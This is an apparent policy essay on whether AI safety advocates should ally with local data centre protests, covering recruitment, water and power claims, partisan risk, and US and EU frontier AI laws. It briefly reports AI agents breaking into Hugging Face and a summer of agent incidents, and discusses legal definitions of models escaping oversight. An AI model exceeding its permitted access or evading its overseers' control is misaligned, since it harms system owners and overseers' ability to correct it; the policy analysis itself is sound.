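Supporters of an alliance can reasonably conclude that AI safety groups won't draw large crowds to protests by talking about extinction. But an environmental argument can persuade people to oppose a data centre without giving them any particular reason to want safer models. The argument that gets people to act may also differ from the one that changes their beliefs. Earlier research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

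An argument that is unpersuasive on average can still be effective at recruiting volunteers. PauseAI doesn't need most people to volunteer, so a message that leaves 99% of a town unmoved could still fill a local chapter if the other 1% took it very seriously.

### Groups that took up the other cause

Humans First, which coordinated the national protests of July 2026, began with AI safety. Joe Allen, a conservative technology writer, says he started discussing the idea with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 two of the center's staff incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it money. It launched in March as a nonpartisan group with left and right wings. In April it became purely conservative, with the Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer as chair, and it later turned to data centres.

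The 142 protests on 18 July were widespread but seem to have been small. About 50 people came to one in California's Imperial County and about a dozen each to those in Atlanta and in Tyler, Texas. If those three and the one in Kenilworth were typical, about 3,700 people took part nationwide. That would still be about 18 times the attendance at the largest AI safety protest held in the United States.

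Few of the protesters seem to have come for AI safety. A website advertising the protests listed concerns about secrecy, water, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Organisers asked for transparency, protection of resources, well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the Kenilworth protest, learned from a journalist that day who Kremer was. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. Other protesters there knew little about Humans First except its name.

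The day did attract some people who were already worried about AI. Eva Cardona, a first-time activist, organised the protest in Tyler because she was alarmed by unregulated AI and wanted to do something more hands-on than writing a Facebook post. An AI safety group with a stall there would probably have recruited a volunteer.

Protests might also help AI safety without changing the protesters' minds. Axios reported that Kremer led a letter from conservative leaders in May calling for strict vetting of AI. In July, she was pressing both causes on members of Congress. If a Republican member thinks she speaks for thousands of angry voters, her views on AI may carry more weight. But she could lose this influence if the member asks those voters what they want. A promise about electricity or water might also satisfy her supporters.

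Food & Water Watch is the clearest example of movement in the other direction. In March 2026 it argued for a halt because of energy, pollution and water, as Common Dreams' *Trump’s Big Tech Pledge Won’t Do* reports. In June it launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. That month it also organised a letter to Congress, which began with the environment and added that AI was causing "lost jobs, social instability, and economic concentration", according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026).

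On 13 November two of its staff, Schlosberg and Jones (2026), went further in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*. They described advances by American AI companies as "huge threats to our economy, democracy, and our planet" and called on the country's leaders to take control. The group had joined the fight over electricity and water, and was now asking for restraints on AI itself. This is the most encouraging case so far for people who hope the protests will lead to support for AI safety.

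It is less clear whether the data centre campaign caused the change. By November Food & Water Watch had seen months of alarming news about AI agents, and it had advised Sanders on a bill that opened with the dangers of AI. Its staff may have changed their minds for the same reasons as other people. They also speak only for their own organisation, and the hundreds of groups in its coalition may not share their new view.

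Public Citizen, a consumer group, does not seem to be another convert, because it was worried about AI well before data centres became a national issue. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called for a moratorium on new generative AI while Joe Biden was president, according to Common Dreams. In March one of its staff criticised technology companies' promises about data centre electricity. On 12 November it and three other non-profits asked a California court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

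Sanders now presents opposition to data centres and AI safety as one cause. In a Senate speech on 2 December he cited a poll showing that 70% of Americans oppose local data centres and noted that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to ban or limit them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He then said that his greatest concern was the future of the human race. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) adds that he plans to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence in January. His opponents can fairly object that the votes he cited were about construction, not superintelligence.

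### Joint protests in Britain

The joint protest that disappointed Phil Hazelden, held in London in February 2026, came from a more deliberate alliance between PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Many mentioned data centres and water. Global Action Plan, which had coordinated several data centre protests around Britain that weekend, supported the march. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest up to then that focused only on the risks of AI.

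The march gave PauseAI's speakers an audience they would not otherwise have had, and participants discussed their fears in small groups afterwards. Such discussion probably does more to change minds than standing in the same crowd. But nobody appears to have checked whether environmentalists left more worried about losing control of AI, or whether they attended PauseAI's later events.

Pull the Plug has kept the causes together, although not quite as PauseAI would choose. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* announced a march in London for 5 December 2026. It connected data centres with misinformation, surveillance and copyright, and called for regulation and more democratic oversight of AI. People signing up could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but those coming because of superintelligence had to choose "Other".

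AI safety groups have also found allies without campaigning against data centres. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, was signed by PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, among others. These organisations have large memberships. Signing commits them to much less than a campaign would, but the statement they signed is at least about AI.

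### When people joined PauseAI

PauseAI's recruitment figures come closest to showing what brings people into AI safety. The Guardian article reports that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They reached 681, about 14 times the rate before the summer, in the September week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

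Campaigns against data centres also attract supporters, but mostly to other organisations. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity better known for defending green belt land, says its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. PauseAI appears to have reported no similar increase after a data centre campaign.

The comparison is imperfect. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin during its record week, which may have drawn some of the new volunteers. Its first rise followed an incident in the same month as the national data centre protests, so the protests could have contributed a little. PauseAI also has groups in 17 countries, most of them far from the American campaigns. And most data centre campaigns have never invited people to join PauseAI, which may explain the lack of recruits.

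If each of the 843 opposition groups in Data Center Watch's estimate has 50 active members, and AI safety groups eventually recruit 1% of those members, the safety groups would gain about 420 people, fewer than PauseAI gained worldwide in one week. At 5% they would gain about 2,100, which would transform most AI safety groups. The group size and both recruitment rates are guesses, but a local chapter could measure its own rate by attending a few meetings and counting how many people get in touch afterwards.

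New volunteers may not stay, however they were recruited. Those who joined after Coxon's warning had at least heard the argument about extinction and decided to help. When PauseAI's Joseph Miller handed out leaflets in south London, people stopped to talk every few minutes, but many were worried about schoolchildren's thinking skills or careless work at the office. Young people were more likely to talk to him about AI "killing everyone".

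### Adding a rule on AI models to local bans

If people at data centre meetings don't raise the dangers of advanced AI, an advocate could raise them. One LessWrong user proposed asking for a clause in each local ban barring AI companies from supplying untested models in the county. The user did not think a moratorium was good policy in itself, but could tolerate one that strengthened opposition to AI and gave safety advocates a stake in it.

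The user imagined suggesting this to a relative who was a county commissioner. She would object that such a rule was more a matter for the state. The user would tell her to pass it anyway and let the companies fight it, because the aim was to make people think about what an untested model is. The same clause could go into ballot measures, which get a message to many voters even when they fail.

Another participant replied that residents and people who fear AI want different things from a ban. A local ban can help residents because they are worried about local effects. Someone worried about AI wherever it runs gains nothing if the data centre moves, and may be worse off if it moves beyond the reach of local laws. The participant compared this with blocking gas pipelines, which can help or harm the climate depending on what people use instead. They also expected towns that ban data centres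 to lose tax revenue and some of their influence over how companies run AI.

The proposal's author replied that residents do care about more than local effects. The two eventually agreed that opponents of AI and opponents of data centres overlap, but not on how much. The other participant saw two somewhat distinct groups and still doubted that local bans would help with wider concerns.

The replies are persuasive about the bans but less so about the clause. It is supposed to work by starting a conversation, but the author concedes that most people might not notice it. Voters who approve a measure because they are worried about their water may learn nothing from a sentence about frontier models near the end. A commissioner who explains the clause at a public meeting would do more good than the clause itself.

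Adding a model-testing requirement to a county's data centre ban could annoy potential allies. A county's authority over AI models is doubtful, so the requirement would give a company another ground for challenging the ban in court. Residents who had spent a year fighting for the ban might then blame the safety advocates. A separate resolution asking the state to require testing would avoid that problem. It would have no legal force, but councillors would still have to discuss what an untested model is.

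### Whether disruptive protest helps moderate groups

Some advocates hope that the protests will help even if they recruit nobody. When one group demands a halt to construction, another that only wants companies to test their models may seem more reasonable. People who study social movements call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also hurt the moderate group, if the public dislikes the radicals and blames everyone who seems to be on their side.

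The closest experiments are about environmental protests. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in Britain that compared 2,573 people who each read one of 100 news articles about disruptive protests with 649 people who had not read one. The articles made the environment more prominent in readers' minds, and their effects on readers' attitudes were mixed but mostly positive.

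With groups of that size, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is about four percentage points. The trial could therefore miss a small effect, even one that would matter in a close vote. It also tested the effect of reading a single article, whereas people who live near a long campaign may read dozens.

Another experiment found more of a trade-off. DeWeerdt (2025), in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, reports that extreme climate protests risk turning people against the group responsible but may increase concern about climate change. Jarren Nylund, one of the researchers, calls this the "climate activist's dilemma". An AI safety group might accept this trade-off if another group's reputation suffered, but it would have more to lose if the public could not tell the groups apart.

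Both experiments measured how protests about climate or the environment affected attitudes to the same subject. AI safety advocates need to know whether a protest about water and electricity makes people more willing to regulate AI models, which would be a much less direct effect. Most data centre campaigns are also not very disruptive. Residents speak at meetings, sign petitions and wave at cars, so research on people who block roads may not be very relevant to their campaigns.

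AI safety groups may seem more radical than data centre opponents. About 60% of Americans support a national moratorium on data centres, while a ban on superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many people. Allying with AI safety activists could make data centre opponents look stranger, so some residents may refuse. The protests are more likely to help a modest testing law than a superintelligence ban, because companies facing a construction ban might present the law as the sensible alternative.

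The research applies more directly to AI protesters who do disrupt things. Members of Pull the Plug have interrupted a hotel dinner and a conference, and one interruption received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Fournes thinks more confrontational direct action, such as protesters gluing themselves to a road, would be "extremely counterproductive" because it would let AI companies call the whole movement criminal. The experiments suggest he is right to worry about the protesters' reputation, but he may be too sure that this would reduce support for their cause.

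## How joining the protests could harm AI safety advocacy

An AI safety group that joins a data centre campaign might gain volunteers but lose its reputation for accuracy or a Republican senator's willingness to meet. Critics have described several such harms, but nobody appears to have measured them, so the evidence is mostly individual cases and the judgement of people who follow AI politics closely. A group can still look for signs of each harm in its own meetings and correspondence.

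### Repeating false claims

Masley's main objection is about honesty. AI safety advocates ask the public to believe that machines may outthink people within a lifetime and could then escape human control, a claim most listeners can't check. If advocates exaggerate a data centre's effect on a local reservoir, which listeners can check, listeners may conclude that the advocates also exaggerate the risk of extinction, or that they think the stakes excuse exaggeration.

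He also worries that if one side uses false statistics to win, its rivals will feel entitled to do the same, since everyone in the AI debate holds some extreme belief about the future. False statistics would also attract recruits who don't question them, when the field needs people with careful judgement.

As far as Masley knows, no AI safety group promotes false environmental claims. But a group could do so by accident if it signs a coalition's statement and so endorses its wording. Food & Water Watch, for example, calls data centres "water-guzzling". Even careful organisations pass on doubtful numbers. The Water Resources Research Center's *Rural Industrial Water Conservation and Reuse* (2026), a University of Arizona fact sheet, repeats an estimate that a 100-word search with a language model uses about half a litre of water. Masley considers the idea that each prompt uses a bottle of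 water mistaken.

### How much water a data centre uses

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a plan for data centres at two sites in and near Tucson, Arizona. The company planned to cool them mainly with reclaimed water, most of which is treated wastewater. The City of Tucson's fact sheet *Project Blue* (2025) is promotional in tone but details the planned water use.

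The main site would have used 870 acre-feet of water a year when complete, or roughly 283 million gallons. The city compares this with the water used by two typical 18-hole golf courses, and the university's figures support the comparison. Golf courses in the parts of Arizona that regulate groundwater use an average of 4.1 acre-feet per acre, so 870 acre-feet would water two courses of about 106 acres each. Together, the two sites would have used 1,910 acre-feet a year, which is 6% of the city's reclaimed supply and no more than 1% of all the water available to the utility, Tucson Water.

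Yet the project would also have been the largest single customer of both Tucson Water and the local electricity company, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Protesters could have accurately said this, but it would have been false to say that the project would drain the city.

The same amount of water can matter far more in a small town. Latitude Media reports that Google used about 550 million gallons in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2025, nearly 40% of the town's consumption. The two Tucson sites would have used more. Hillsboro, a larger Oregon city, publishes the combined water use of its several data centres, most recently in a notice (City of Hillsboro, 2026).

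| Place | Data centres | Million gallons a year | Share of local water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona | Two proposed sites | 622 | At most 1% of supply |
| The Dalles, Oregon | Google's sites, 2025 | About 550 | Nearly 40% of use |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | All data centres, 2025 | 111 | 1.76% of use |

Advocates can't safely tell residents that data centres never strain a water supply. Annual totals can hide a problem on the hottest days, when cooling systems use the most water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of public water systems, describes a data centre in Newton County, Georgia, that asked for 6 million gallons a day, possibly more than the county had to spare. Google's head of infrastructure, Ben Townsend, argues that people wrongly treat such maximum figures as everyday use. He is right about consumption, but a utility still has to build pipes and treatment plants that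 can supply the maximum.

Winning an argument about water may also achieve little. Tucson's council rejected the Project Blue data centre in August 2025. The developer, Beale, then switched to a closed-loop air cooling system that would not use the local water supply, and continued the project under the county's jurisdiction. By December it was close to final approval, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), although Amazon, the planned operator, had withdrawn. Air cooling generally uses more electricity, so the new design reduced the project's demand for local water but probably increased its demand for power.

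### Local harms with better evidence

Air pollution is a stronger complaint against data centres that burn fuel on site. Elon Musk's AI company ran 35 gas turbines in the Boxtown neighbourhood of Memphis without pollution controls or adequate permits, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. Brookings reports that residents already faced an unusually high risk of cancer, that a community group set up its own monitoring and that the NAACP, a civil rights group, sued. AI Now also expects data centre pollution to cause 600,000 additional asthma cases a year in the United States by 2030. But that projection is national and AI Now campaigns against data centres, so a local group would do better to cite the permits and measurements for its own site.

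Electricity prices are a reasonable concern, but the effect of one data centre is hard to isolate. Fortune reports that households in Indiana paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than in the previous year. That figure includes every cause of higher bills, and it comes from Citizens Action Coalition, which has helped to stop at least a dozen data centres in the state. The group also looked at the first case under a state law meant to make data centres pay 80% of the costs, and found that ordinary customers would still pay nearly 40%. According to Tucson's fact sheet, Project Blue would lower the utility's cost of service by spreading fixed costs over more sales. The effect on bills depends on the rates that regulators approve, so an advocate should read the rate filing before making a claim about it.

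Noise from generators and cooling equipment affects fewer people, but it is easy to check. Residents near an existing data centre can measure it.

The best reply to Masley's objection is that an AI safety group can support residents on these points without saying anything false about water. The group could protect itself by checking the source of every number on a leaflet before handing it out. If legislators' staff start asking about the leaflet in meetings about AI models, the group has probably already lost some of their trust.

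### Persuading people that AI is useless

False claims about waste may reduce trust in the people who repeat them and also keep others from taking AI's risks seriously. Masley argues that it is hard to think a prompt is an outrageous waste and also believe it does something powerful. When he began writing about AI's environmental effects, he kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was terrible for the environment. They had never seen how fast the models improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously.

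Some critics of data centres see water depletion and strain on power grids as real harms, and warnings of catastrophe largely as marketing. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) take this position in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, arguing that AI companies benefit from such warnings because a product that could destroy civilisation must be impressive. They also cite an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI coding tools, but it tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

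Their paper shows that concern about resources and disbelief in catastrophic risk can go together, but not that one causes the other. People who already think AI is useless may simply find environmental arguments appealing. Luccioni and LaCroix would object to an alliance because they think protests that present AI as a single, almost unstoppable force help AI companies. They might therefore see an AI safety group's placards as damaging to the environmental campaign.

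People can also believe that something is wasteful and dangerous, as many do about nuclear weapons. By November, Food & Water Watch had begun to describe advanced AI as a threat, and it still complained about water. An organiser could test Masley's worry by asking new members what they expect AI to be able to do in five years, then asking again after a few months of campaigning. If more of them answer "nothing useful", the campaign may be making them harder to persuade about safety.

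### Giving politicians credit for the wrong policy

Masley illustrates his worry about moratoria with two candidates, one who wants to regulate AI companies heavily to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centres. He fears that voters would consider the second candidate tougher on AI and see no need for a law on frontier models as well. He thinks voters don't think about AI enough to be sure of demanding both.

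Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing from outside AI safety, raise a similar concern in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They applaud people for coming together over data centres but worry that the issue is distracting them from the wealth and political influence of AI companies. Brookings expects that moratoria may quiet local resistance for a while without slowing projects already under way. If so, politicians would feel less pressure to act just when advocates needed them to.

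Pallone is the clearest example in support of Masley's view. He called for a national moratorium, but the safeguards he is known to have sought in return concern pollution, siting and electricity bills. The race for governor of Wisconsin also supports Masley's view, since both candidates ended up competing to look tough on data centres. But governors have more power over permits than over frontier models, and that alone might lead a candidate to talk about data centres.

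Bernie Sanders is the best counterexample to Masley's argument. Six months after introducing his moratorium, he proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is far stricter than most laws on AI models. Hawley is a mixed case, because he is investigating OpenAI but would end his moratorium in return for protection from higher electricity rates. Both men were worried about AI before they opposed data centres, so they are weak evidence about the politicians Masley has in mind, who adopt a moratorium because it is popular and have no particular view about AI.

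There seems to be a real but avoidable risk that politicians will substitute a data centre moratorium for regulation of AI models. When a politician backs a moratorium, an AI safety group could publicly ask where they stand on testing frontier models, which would make it harder to treat the moratorium as a complete AI policy. Advocates will know that substitution is happening if they ask a legislator to support a bill on AI models and the legislator cites a vote on data centres instead.

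### Becoming associated with one party

The LessWrong post that criticised Sanders's bill in March 2026 warned that opponents could use the bill to portray AI safety as left-wing environmentalism. Its author acknowledged that Sanders had talked mainly about AI itself, but thought people would connect a ban on data centres with water and energy whatever he said. The author pointed to investors and technologists who turned against progressive politics before the 2024 election and later influenced the Trump administration's AI policy.

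The opposition in towns and counties includes conservatives. Conservative farmers helped block the data centre in Howell Township, a Tea Party organiser leads Humans First, and Governor Abbott imposed a pause in Texas. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, has supported a moratorium in South Carolina, according to Brookings. An AI safety group that joins residents like these at a planning meeting is unlikely to look like part of the Democratic Party.

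The fear has more basis in Congress. Every sponsor of the House moratorium bill by the end of August was a Democrat, and Hawley was the first Republican senator to want a federal moratorium of any kind. Some on the left also claim the movement as their own. Jacobin describes the protests as the outline of a working-class coalition that "many of us on the Left have always dreamed of", in a passage that also celebrates the farmers of Howell Township.

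Endorsing Sanders's bill therefore carries a greater partisan risk than joining a local campaign. A group could reduce this risk by working with Republicans who oppose data centres, though appearing beside someone like Kremer might alienate Democrats. A partisan split would show first in the lists of bills' sponsors. The post's claim will have proved correct if bills on AI models that used to attract sponsors from both parties begin to attract only Democrats, and Republican offices give data centres as the reason.

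### Leicht's case against the politics of a pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks even support from both parties could be a trap. In *Press Play To Continue*, which he published shortly after Sanders introduced the bill, he argues that people who care only about catastrophic risk should still oppose a pause. His argument is about how politicians would behave, and it has several steps:

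1. A pause appeals to the populist left and the populist right, but not to the moderates whose votes decide most federal bills. Ideas that Sanders and Hawley have shared before, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success. "Clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators," he writes.
2. If the coalition did grow large enough, groups worried about jobs, wealth or the environment would have more members and better lobbyists than AI safety groups. When the negotiators had to give something up, they would drop what safety advocates need most, such as export controls or limits on how companies use AI internally.
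3. A pause in one country would send chips, money and researchers elsewhere, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy. It therefore needs a treaty, and a single country that refused to sign could become the new centre of AI development.
4. A treaty takes years, while politicians want an achievement before the next election. They would pass the domestic part and promise to deal with the rest later.

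Leicht concludes that the version of a pause most likely to pass is also the most harmful. He starts from the view that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. People who think the present course leads to disaster have less to lose from disrupting it, though they still have reason to fear a badly designed pause.

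Leicht also rejects the hope that a radical demand will make moderate ones look reasonable. That only works if moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead attacked the bill within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other moderates to find that condemning a pause is an easy way to show they aren't against technology. Any who did borrow from the radicals would take the popular argument about jobs and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

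Events since then have mostly supported Leicht's prediction about Congress. The Democratic leaders in both chambers have not endorsed a moratorium, and Hawley's version has no safety condition, which is the kind of loss Leicht expected in negotiations. His prediction about moderates was less accurate. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that the industry should pace frontier development, a milder version of the pause he thought nobody respectable would support. But they said this after a summer of alarming incidents with AI agents, so the campaign for a moratorium deserves little of the credit.

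Leicht observes that a similar coalition succeeded in fighting attempts to override state AI laws, because people with different motives can easily unite to stop something. By the same reasoning, AI safety groups and residents should find it much easier to defeat a data centre together than to write a national law. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to count on people at a local meeting to support a treaty, but only a weak reason to avoid the meeting.

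He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then add independent audits, and leave stricter laws until the audits show what they should fix. Advocates who share his fear can check how a moratorium's provisions change as it gains support. If new sponsors join only after someone removes the export controls or the safety review, his prediction is coming true.

### Making AI more expensive without slowing training

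A deal made in May 2026 gives some support to Masley's objection that limiting construction makes AI more expensive for the public but barely affects training. Anthropic agreed to use computing power at Colossus, the Memphis data centre that Musk's company built, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 chips. *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this would help subscribers who had complained about usage limits on its Claude models. If a company gives extra computing power to its customers, it may also cut their share first when there is a shortage.

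Large AI companies are also well placed to overcome local opposition. Goldman reports that the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and construction began less than two months after the vote. A smaller developer with an ordinary cloud customer might have given up. If this case is typical, protests would raise costs for the rest of the industry and leave frontier companies with a larger share of the data centres that get built.

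But one deal doesn't show how companies would respond to a long shortage. A company that rations its customers' use loses income it needs for its next training run. Some advocates would also welcome less use of AI because it would give people fewer chances to misuse it. Masley's objection is strongest against a short or local restriction, which a company can absorb by rationing customers' use for a while.

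One sign that the protests are backfiring would be prices rising and usage limits tightening while companies keep releasing better models at the same pace. That would suggest the shortage of computing power was hurting users without slowing AI development. Another would be companies spreading their computers over many smaller sites to avoid opposition, which would make it harder for governments to inspect training.

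### Vandalism and threats

A few people have gone beyond protest. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. Others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and left graffiti that included "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Mila seems a poor target even on their own terms, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

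Luccioni and LaCroix do not connect either incident with an AI safety group, and almost all opposition to data centres consists of meetings, petitions and peaceful marches. But the public may not distinguish between people who call themselves opponents of AI. A threat against an engineer or an official would be worse than broken windows. A group that joins a coalition should find out whether its partners have a rule against violence and enforce it. It should worry if people joke about sabotage or share officials' home addresses in the campaign's private chats and nobody objects.

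Conspiracy theories are a more common embarrassment. Goldman, who follows several Facebook groups that oppose data centres, says these theories have begun to crowd out residents' real complaints. Some posts describe the buildings as tools for "population control", and one claimed that Nvidia was installing small data centres outside new homes to eventually "implant" people. AI safety advocates already have to explain that superintelligence isn't science fiction, and being associated with such posts could make that harder.

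### How Masley could be wrong, and what silence costs

Masley says the main way he could be wrong is if the backlash builds into a national moratorium with strict export controls. Otherwise, he expects the protests to bring all of the harms he describes and almost none of the benefits. The Sanders bill contains an export ban but is unlikely to pass while Trump is president, so this exception gives advocates little reason to join the protests yet.

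He also admits that he may have talked himself into a view of data centres that conveniently suits his beliefs about AI. He thinks residents who knew all the costs and benefits would usually choose to allow a data centre, and this opinion deserves particular suspicion. Residents of Boxtown would have good reason to disagree with it, and advocates can accept his argument for honesty without sharing it.

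Staying away from the protests also carries a risk. Residents who learn about a project late, from officials who weren't allowed to discuss it, may distrust anyone who corrects their figures but doesn't join them. Technology companies often negotiate with officials through shell companies and secrecy agreements, as Latitude Media reports. In Tucson, the city manager conceded on the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* web page that secrecy agreements had left a "communication void". For years, Google did not disclose its water use in The Dalles. The company and the city agreed to publish the figures only when they settled a court case between the city and The Oregonian, a newspaper that had requested the records. In one recent survey, reported by Spotlight PA (2026), only 7% of voters said they trusted the heads of technology companies to make decisions that affect their lives.

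The public also does not always reward accuracy. One sympathetic reader told Masley that it was hard to show that honesty had helped effective altruism, the movement to which Masley and many AI safety advocates belong, although it had won that reader over. A group that only corrects residents will probably persuade few of them, even if its numbers are good.

Masley still wants advocates to talk to the protesting residents, as they would to intelligent friends who have got one question wrong. At a meeting about Project Blue, an advocate could have said that the main site would use about as much water as two golf courses, and that its demand for up to 600 megawatts of electricity deserved closer scrutiny. The advocate could then have asked whether anyone planned to train AI models there.

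## How regulating AI developers is meant to reduce the risk

An advocate who asked that question in Tucson would have depended on the developer's goodwill for an answer, because the three American state laws on frontier AI don't require companies to disclose where they train their models. They do require measures such as a published safety plan and prompt reports of serious incidents. Supporters of regulation expect rules like these, or stronger ones, to make AI safer even if companies build every data centre they want. This requires someone to notice a danger, have the legal power to act on it, and do so in time.

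### What four current laws require

California enacted the country's first frontier AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports. Governor Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

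The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take most of their definitions from SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later rounds of training. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

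The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The compliance guide *EU AI Act* puts the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

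| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
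| Illinois SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission; evaluate models; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |

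Developers sell the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together have become a national standard in practice.

Under the revenue test, however, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework. The main penalties in all three states also apply only to large developers. The American penalties are tiny for the companies that have to pay them. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue.

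### Safety plans and incident reports

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a strategy that starts with structured transparency to build the evidence that future regulation will need. A developer has to explain how it would recognise a dangerous model and what it would do about one. Officials, journalists and rival companies can then compare that plan with other companies' plans and with what the developer does. Legislators learn which precautions are practical and can make them compulsory for everyone.

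The law also gives some force to promises companies used to make voluntarily. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. These rules apply to a stage of development that a review before release would miss.

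The main weakness of SB 53 is that each developer sets its own standard. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company therefore has a legal reason to promise little, since a vague framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. The company can also weaken its existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

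Outsiders will not see everything either. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Their incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

Employees can fill part of that gap. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower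 laws. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

### Independent audits

A regulator who reads only what developers write about themselves may never learn that a company is ignoring its own framework. Illinois tries to solve this by requiring every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this independent verification. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

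The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

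Audits are supposed to reduce risk by making it likely that someone will find out if a developer makes false safety promises or neglects real ones. A manager who expects an auditor in March has a reason to make sure staff run the safety tests in February. If the auditor finds a problem anyway, the attorney general has evidence for a lawsuit, and the company's customers and investors have a reason to complain.

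The auditor only checks whether the company did what it said it would do, so a company could follow a poor safety plan perfectly and still pass. This is the weakest part of this approach, and hiring better auditors wouldn't fix it. An auditor can recommend improvements to how a company complies, but the law sets no minimum level of safety to audit against.

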